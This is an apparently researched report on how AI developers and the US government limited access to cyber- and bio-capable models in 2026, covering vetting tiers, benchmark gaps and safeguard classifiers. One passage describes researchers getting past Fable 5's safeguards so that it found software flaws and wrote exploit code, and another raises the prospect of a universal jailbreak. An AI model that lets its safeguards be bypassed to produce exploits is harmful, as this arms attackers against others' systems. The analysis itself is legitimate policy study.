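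A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, explained the launch by saying the company had become more confident in its protections. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. Fable 5's safeguards were less precise than that, which makes the two statements easier to reconcile. Penn told Axios that they were "deliberately more conservative" at launch and would catch some legitimate scientific and security work. Anthropic could release the model sooner because it accepted turning away some harmless requests.

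In early data, at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any request going to Opus, according to Nolan, so most customers would rarely have noticed the safeguards. But that figure averages over all customers, most of whom presumably never ask about software exploits or viruses. A security researcher would have run into the safeguards far more often, though the average doesn't show how much more.

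Anthropic put its best model on general sale as Fable 5, but without its best security capability, so for such a researcher it was hardly an improvement on what was already available. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tasks, because the classifiers detected those tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was far ahead of both, though only modestly better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated operations, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%, according to figures Epoch AI collected from Anthropic's launch post.

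From April to early June, Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, which fits the broad claim that the strongest models are the hardest to get. From 9 June, it restricted only a set of skills within a model that everyone could use for other things. This counts against the broad claim and fits only the narrower one about domain capability.

### What the November scores show

The two products have stayed paired since, apart from an interruption in June when the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic released version 5.1 of each in September and version 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes scores on fourteen benchmarks, mostly under Fable's name because the two products share a model. Where Anthropic gives a separate score for Mythos, it attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards. There are four such benchmarks:

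| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 74.6% | 75.3% | Not given | 58.7%, safeguards on |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | Not given | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6%, safeguards off |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | Not given | 89.6% | 78.3% | 81.3%, safeguards off |
| De novo binder design (proteins) | Not given | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6%, safeguards off |

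On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2, which customers can use without special approval, scored 0.7 percentage points below Mythos. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and a difference this small could be partly chance. Fable 5.2 scored 6.5 points above the best rival in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 22 points above the previous public version, Fable 5.1. For this kind of work, the gap between the two public versions was about thirty times the gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos.

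Anthropic gives one score for both products on ten other benchmarks, which cover subjects such as coding, office work and robotics. If Anthropic is right that safeguards account for any difference between the products, the public can buy essentially all of the model's measured ability in those areas. The most capable model Anthropic has released is, for most purposes, available to anyone who pays, which is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that the most capable models are released under the tightest access restrictions.

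The other three rows have no score for Fable. The safeguards should matter most on these tests, so the table omits the comparison that would best show how restrictive Fable is. The 0.7-point gap on Terminal-Bench-Science is not a substitute, because the safeguards intervene only some of the time on that test, while they might intervene on nearly every task in a pure security test.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's apps still send flagged security requests to Opus 4.8, a model from May. Mythos has improved twice since June, when Mythos 5 scored more than double Opus 4.8 on CyScenarioBench. If Fable's classifiers still catch most security work, the gap between what approved and ordinary customers can do has probably grown, even though both are paying for the same model. Its size is hard to estimate because the benchmark seems to have changed. In June the benchmark's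 developer told Epoch AI that different companies' scores were comparable, but according to Anthropic's November table, each company's scores come from different tasks.

The loss may be smaller in biology, because flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic has also changed the biology safeguards since Fable 5 to catch fewer harmless requests. But without a Fable score on protein design, the smaller loss is only a guess.

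The Opus 5.5 column also complicates the claim, because for a while Anthropic sold its strongest model for security work to anyone while restricting Mythos 5.1, which was weaker at that work. Opus 5.5 is cheaper and generally weaker than Fable, but with its safeguards off, it beat Mythos 5.1 on both security tests and on protein design. In October, when Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted users, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described Opus 5.5 as the company's "most capable cyber model yet".

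The public could not necessarily use Opus 5.5 for such work, because the scores in the table are for the model without safeguards, and ordinary customers had them on. A model's name, Opus or Mythos, is therefore a poor guide to how tightly Anthropic controls what it can do. A better guide is whether a customer can get the safeguards reduced, which Anthropic decides through its verification programmes.

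### The verification programmes

Anthropic has two of these trusted-access programmes, one for security professionals and one for life sciences researchers. The security programme began with the weaker models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it was about to add new safeguards to an Opus model, and it said that security professionals whose work was disrupted by the safeguards would be able to apply for an exemption. Until October, approved professionals received reduced safeguards only on certain Opus and Sonnet models. Mythos was available separately, through Glasswing.

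In August the company extended the benefits of Mythos 5 to more customers without giving them direct access to the model. Customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returned a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they could not give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. A customer who only receives a patch has much less opportunity to do so.

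On 6 October it merged the direct routes. The security programme now has three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
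| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

In April, Anthropic itself chose a few dozen large organisations to receive access and left out independent researchers. Six months later, it was taking applications for a stronger Mythos model from anyone who could prove their identity and a suitable purpose, and it now invites independent researchers to apply. An individual on a paid plan can apply for the lowest tier with a government-issued photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie.

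The higher tiers are much harder to enter. A testing firm needs evidence of its expertise, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Organisations must also attest to background checks and strict controls on their devices and accounts. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access. Some activities, including extortion and causing physical damage, are off limits in every tier.

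Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to use the models for clients has to apply again. Anthropic can withdraw approval at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules. In October, Anthropic also listed grounds for rejection that had little to do with an organisation's competence, such as a legal environment in which someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

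Researchers can apply to Anthropic's life-sciences programme for advanced capabilities, including Mythos 5.2, and teams whose legitimate work triggers Fable's biology safeguards can ask for adjusted ones. Anthropic has published less about this programme than about its security programme, and its model pages give no comparable list of tiers, user limits and decision times.

Every tier of the security programme includes Mythos, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with safeguards that depend on the tier. A user with Defense Access therefore doesn't get all of Mythos's capabilities, and a user without approval faces security restrictions on Sonnet, a weaker model, as well as on Fable. If Anthropic restricted access mainly by general capability, it would have little reason to vet people before reducing Sonnet's safeguards. The programme makes more sense as a way to control who can use any of Anthropic's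 recent models for risky security work.

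## How OpenAI and Google restrict cybersecurity and biology models

OpenAI was vetting security professionals two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Google opened a similar programme in September 2026. Both companies take broadly the same approach as Anthropic. They sell their main models to everyone, with safeguards on security work, and offer approved defenders a less restricted option, which is sometimes a stronger model and sometimes the public model with fewer refusals. When only the refusals differ, greater capability in the model itself can't be the reason for restricting access.

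### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security work, as a pilot on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to judge the user as well as the request because a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" looks the same from a maintainer and from an attacker. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals, and researchers who needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only tier.

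On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the 40 or so organisations getting Mythos Preview. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, because most of OpenAI's thousands would get existing models with looser safeguards. Only users in the highest tiers could request the new security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI did not say how many.

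OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria and automated checks instead. OpenAI still decides who gets access, but it asks less of applicants than Anthropic does for its higher tiers. Organisations applying for access must identify themselves, describe their relationship with OpenAI and their intended use, and accept extra contract terms. From 1 June, individuals who wanted the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, and from 1 September, OpenAI required hardware security keys for all individual accounts.

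OpenAI may also limit access when it knows less about who is using a model and why. In April, the company warned that it might limit its permissive models for this reason when it does not retain a customer's data, or when the customer reaches the models through another firm's platform.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the models' responses to users with and without approval. The company asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a harmless alternative, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For an approved user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it refused to run the exploit against a live internet address. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do that. Even for approved users, GPT-5.5's safeguards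 were meant to block stealing passwords, deploying malicious software and attacking other people's systems.

In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models without the filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds the specialised Cyber models, for people whose authorised work includes developing exploits or attacking systems to test them. Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier.

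Many more firms benefit indirectly, because in June OpenAI began letting security companies, including Cisco and Cloudflare, build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products they offer customers. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure. Since it is subsidising access, OpenAI is probably more concerned about who gets in than about keeping the number small.

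### Stronger models or fewer refusals

OpenAI has released four generations of security models since April, each based on a general-purpose model. Their advantage over that model has varied a good deal:

| Restricted model | Based on | Compared with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April) | GPT-5.4 | Fewer refusals and some added skills |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview (May) | GPT-5.5 | Fewer refusals, little or no added skill |
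| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version (June) | GPT-5.5 | Fewer refusals and higher scores on three security benchmarks |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (August) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Far fewer refusals; better at some security tasks, worse at others |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | GPT-6 Astra | Extra security training; size of its lead unclear |

GPT-5.4-Cyber could analyse compiled software, which is how most programs reach users, without its source code. OpenAI presented this as a new capability but published no scores with the announcement, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from greater skill and how much from fewer refusals.

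The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber is the clearest case of a model restricted because it refuses fewer requests, rather than because it is more capable. OpenAI said it had trained the preview mainly to be more permissive, did not intend a significant increase in capability over GPT-5.5, and did not expect the preview to score highest on every security test. The preview went to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, while anyone could buy GPT-5.5, which had roughly the same abilities but refused more requests.

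The full version, released to trusted defenders in June, was also a stronger model. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gap was larger on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. There it scored 39.5% against 25.95%. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests longer searches for flaws in complex software, it scored 69.8% against 63.1%. OpenAI still recommended ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most defenders.

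GPT-5.6-Cyber has the best data on refusals. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as ones about getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these completion rates:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
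| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference to these requests, because OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse them. Daybreak Blue customers therefore had little more access than the public for this kind of work, while Red customers had much more. The test covers only the riskiest requests, and Blue is meant for more routine defensive work.

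The tighter restrictions on GPT-5.6-Cyber did not come with a comparable increase in skill over GPT-5.6 Sol. Cyber beat Sol at ExploitGym and at finding previously unknown flaws. It did worse on a test that included writing up the flaws it found, which OpenAI attributed to its sometimes shorter reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit development, within the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. So once OpenAI had removed the filters, the less restricted model was stronger on some security tasks.

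In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI calls the model "a major leap in security research" and says it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and developed working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). On ExploitGym it scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These scores are not comparable with the ones from June, because OpenAI switched to its own version of the test in August. Both comparisons are with previous-generation models, so the improvements combine any gains from security training with those inherited from GPT-6 Astra, which was already on general release.

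OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to selected customers in its Daybreak Red tier and said it would extend access to the rest of the tier. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the narrow release to concern that attackers could use the model to greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

### A model rated Critical, on general release

GPT-6 Astra is a harder test of the claim than any of the Cyber models because it was both OpenAI's strongest general model and exceptionally good at attacking software. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a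 general goal. Earlier models had reached only the level below, "High".

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions, including during training. OpenAI also delayed the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

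Later testing confirmed the rating. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. It also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, far above Mythos Preview's score in CAISI's tests, although the set-ups may have differed. Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive security tasks, worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

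OpenAI still released Astra broadly about a month after the August warning. The public version reviews code for security problems and writes patches but refuses more advanced requests, such as creating an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to expand that access through Daybreak.

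This closely resembles how Anthropic split Fable from Mythos. OpenAI gave Astra, its best model, its most serious cybersecurity rating but did not limit who could use it. Instead, OpenAI delayed the release by some weeks and then restricted certain requests. This is strong evidence against the broad version of the claim, because if general capability were enough to make OpenAI limit a model to approved users, it would presumably have limited Astra.

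### Biology at OpenAI

OpenAI has similarly restricted its general models in biology. In June 2025, as these models approached the High level for biological risk, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, outside experts and tighter security. Two months later, it released GPT-5 with limits on biology requests.

OpenAI also has a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind. Comparing its scores with the public flagship's on the same biology tests, with safeguards off for both, would show whether it is a stronger model or mainly a more permissive one. OpenAI's security models are a poor guide, because two versions of GPT-5.5-Cyber released six weeks apart differed on this point. The evidence that OpenAI restricts models because of their domain capability is therefore good in cybersecurity but only suggestive in biology.

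### Google's small restricted models

On 21 July 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, its first restricted security model of the year. It is a small model, a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash fine-tuned to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models. In *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Google limited the Cyber version to governments and trusted partners, who would use it through CodeMender, an agent that repairs code. The other two models in the announcement were general-purpose and did not have this restriction.

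The specialised model found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, compared with 47 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Quartz (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) gave the technology's "dual-use nature" as the reason for the limited pilot and said it wanted defenders to have a head start. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published prices, selection criteria or a date for general release.

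Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, like OpenAI's Voice Engine, was a small model that its developer restricted because of one risky skill. Google presented it as a cheaper alternative to large models, yet it was harder to get than Fable 5, a far stronger general model that anyone could buy in late July. It is a better example than Voice Engine because Google published a direct comparison with the ordinary version, in which the restricted version found eight more flaws in one piece of software. That margin is small, so Google did not need a dramatic jump in ability to justify the restriction.

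Google made this kind of access permanent on 2 September with the Fairwind Program. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reported more than 650 partners. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms whose software many others depend on. The program first offered Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, again from the cheaper line. Google restricted the specialised model but not the CodeMender tool, which any Google Cloud customer could still use with Google's public models.

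Organisations apply to Google's programme through their Google Cloud account team. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their own security, incident-response or penetration-testing staff, and must track how those employees use it. Partners can simulate authorised attacks and take apart malicious software for defence or academic research, but they can't share or resell access. These terms are written for organisations, but OpenAI and Anthropic also take applications from individuals. An independent researcher may therefore find Google's programme the hardest of the three to enter, even though it had more than three times as many partners at launch as Anthropic's Glasswing had in June.

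### Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon

Four weeks later, on 30 September, Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, a general model for software engineering, office work and security. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it went first to a select group of Fairwind members. They received it without its cybersecurity safeguards, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers were next, but *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala) noted that Google had not confirmed a general launch date.

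Google reportedly made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October. It published its safety account of the model, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), on the same day, which is consistent with that date but doesn't prove it. If the date is right, approved defenders had exclusive access to Argon for thirteen days.

For those two weeks, Google gave fewer people access to its best announced model than to its second best, as the single-developer version of the claim predicts. As with Mythos Preview, the pattern of access alone can't show whether the restriction was due to general or domain capability. Google's choice of first users is better evidence. It could have started with its largest customers or with scientists, but it chose people who defend computer systems and removed the safeguards that would have hindered them.

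Google also restricted its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reported on 29 October that only vetted defenders could use it for the time being. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, and Google said it beat rival models on vulnerability benchmarks. Those tests cover only security, so they do not show whether Carbon was also Google's best model overall. With Argon and Carbon, Google has twice in a month restricted access to a frontier model at launch, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did with its autumn flagships. If Google keeps doing this, the claim that the most capable models have the tightest access restrictions will describe its launches quite well, at least for the first few weeks after each one.

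### Access programmes for academics

Developers also run programmes that give researchers free or discounted access, and some of these exclude people for reasons largely unrelated to a model's capabilities. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of 15 such programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026. Ten met her criteria, which included being open to applications and publishing their terms. Frontier AI companies ran six of the ten (two by OpenAI and four by Anthropic), a public agency ran one, and universities or groups of institutions ran the other three.

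Lavinda had an AI model classify each programme's terms in two separate passes. In both, the model found that five of the ten programmes excluded otherwise suitable researchers if they worked at the wrong type of institution.

Most of these programmes hand out credits or seats, and a researcher who is turned away can often still pay for the same models, so the filter mostly affects price. Anthropic's verification programme for the life sciences is an exception because it controls access to capabilities that other customers can't buy. Lavinda considered comparing programmes by the capability of the models they offered but dropped the idea because her data did not record capability. The study therefore can't show whether access to stronger models is more tightly filtered.

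Winning an award may not give a researcher usable access. In eight or nine of the ten programmes, depending on the coding pass, the public terms did not make clear how a researcher could use an award without further action by their institution. Lavinda, a chemist, also followed her own case. She had won a 25-seat workspace for her research team, but her university required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after requesting one, she had a ticket number and no decision. One case is little evidence of how common such delays are, but this one arose from the university's procedure, which would have applied equally to a weaker model.

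### General or domain capability

In April, OpenAI wrote that it expected its current kind of safeguards to be sufficient for releasing "upcoming more powerful models" broadly, but that models it had trained to be more permissive in cybersecurity would need "more restrictive deployments". Under that policy, greater general capability is not a reason to limit who can use a model, though OpenAI added that it would need stronger defences in the long run. It has mostly followed this policy, releasing GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to everyone but restricting access to their Cyber versions. GPT-5.6 is a partial exception because it began with a limited preview, but the US government had a part in that.

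At both companies, access restrictions therefore track a model's capability in cybersecurity or biology much more closely than its general capability. The best evidence is Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which was weaker overall than many public models but better at security than its own public version.

Domain capability still needs a careful definition, because OpenAI restricted the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber even though it was hardly more skilled than the public GPT-5.5. The main difference was that the preview refused fewer requests. The version of the claim that fits OpenAI best is therefore about what a customer can get a model to do in a dangerous field, which depends on refusals as much as on skill. Google's handling of Argon and Carbon also fits this version, but it could instead reflect a general policy of holding back its strongest models. If Google also released a future flagship with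 no particular strength in security to approved users first, that would suggest a general policy.

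## Restrictions set by governments

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview in June 2026, at the US government's request. Two weeks earlier, the government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had taken both models offline. Before that month, developers had made nearly all the decisions about who could use their models. The government's decisions are useful evidence because it earns nothing from a model's sales and so lacks the usual commercial motives, though it may have political reasons to treat one company more harshly than another.

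### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. He gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cybersecurity skills of AI models, and to design a voluntary review framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how skilled a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

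A participating developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and would work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who got it early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to these partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners could have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

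A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. But both the draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing, and on paper a developer could ignore the arrangement.

The order fits the claim if capability is measured within a specific domain, because its threshold concerns only cybersecurity. A model could lead every general ranking and still not meet the threshold. Trump also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

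### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

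The directive allowed any American to keep using Fable 5 but barred foreign engineers who had helped build it from doing so. In practice, no customer could use the model.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

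Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but at least one outside expert also rejected the government's case. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a Stanford University security specialist who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the directive.

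If the government had acted only on what the Amazon researchers got Fable to do, it would have had to restrict many older models too. A better argument for treating Fable differently is that only safeguards separate its customers from Mythos's hacking skills, so a minor bypass might be a sign that a worse one exists. Anthropic thought that someone would probably one day find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked skills. On this argument, the restriction followed the capability of the underlying model rather than anything Fable's users had obtained.

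Politics may also have played a part. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

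### How the two models returned

On 26 June, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), but its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Bove puts the number of approved US companies and federal agencies at over 100. For the next few days, these organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5, which Anthropic had made safer for the public. If capability means what a customer can get a product to do, this is the reverse of what the claim predicts. The government seems to have been more comfortable letting organisations it knew use a dangerous model than letting unknown users have a safer one.

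The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Its notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for exporting them. The change also covered "deemed" exports, in which a foreign national is given access to a technology inside the country. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after Anthropic had switched it off. Anthropic announced the same day that it had also restored Mythos 5, although on 30 June it was still negotiating access for some of its Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

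Fable came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The directive affected who could use Fable for less than three weeks, but it continued to affect which requests Fable would answer because Anthropic kept the classifier and planned only to make it more precise.

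Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing. It said it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, and it is not clear whether officials made any of them a condition of lifting the controls.

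### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day the government partly cleared Mythos 5. The series consisted of the flagship Sol, the mid-range Terra, and the cheapest model, Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was starting the release with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* put the number at around 20 companies and reported that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI did not name them.

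*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the approval process as sharing names with the government and receiving feedback. OpenAI also called its participation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position, but the request came from a government that had just forced its main rival's best models offline. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and had expected that it might have to stagger the release. Axios reported that it had not expected the government to require approval for each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 customers.

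In the announcement, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", saying such processes kept the best tools from users, developers and defenders who needed them. The company said it had agreed because it thought a short preview was the surest way to reach everyone within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the government for deciding "company by company" who got access without any law or process behind it.

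The government had some reason to be cautious about Sol's capability. In OpenAI's tests, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview at developing exploits while producing about a third as much text. However, it had not reached the Critical level in OpenAI's safety policy. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own.

The restriction on Terra is much harder to explain by capability. OpenAI described Terra as comparable to GPT-5.5 at half the price, and anyone could already buy GPT-5.5. Luna was weaker than Terra. If the government had wanted to withhold only new capability, it could have asked OpenAI to hold back Sol and release the other two. Its request covered the whole series, so access did not tighten with capability within the GPT-5.6 family.

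The general release came on 9 July (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), after a thirteen-day preview. Some of that delay might have happened anyway, since OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before a wider launch and cited its uncertainty about Sol's risks as a reason for releasing it in phases.

The table shows who could use each model over these weeks.

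| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | A small group of Glasswing partners | Any customer | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | Over 100 approved US organisations | No customers | About 20 approved companies |
| 1 to 8 July | Approved partners | Any customer | Approved companies |
| From 9 July | Approved partners | Any customer | Any customer |

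From 26 to 30 June, the public could not buy the newest flagship model from Anthropic or OpenAI, but could still buy Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For these two companies, the broad version of the claim was closer to the truth then than at any time since Anthropic put Fable on sale.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to decide which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC's account, as relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. In the version Quartz (2026) relayed, Gold Eagle was a clearinghouse that would give a central government body authority over which partners joined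 new releases. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

Both accounts could be true if a developer is free to stay out of the programme but, once in it, has to accept the government's choice of customers. That arrangement would still go further than the June order, in which Trump asked for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and, separately, a framework through which developers and officials would choose early partners together.

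The word "voluntary" may also mean little in practice. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, who called the arrangement "soft compliance". In her view, a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The events of June support her view. If Politico's report is right, Anthropic resisted a request and received an order, while OpenAI agreed to a request and had its model on general sale thirteen days later.

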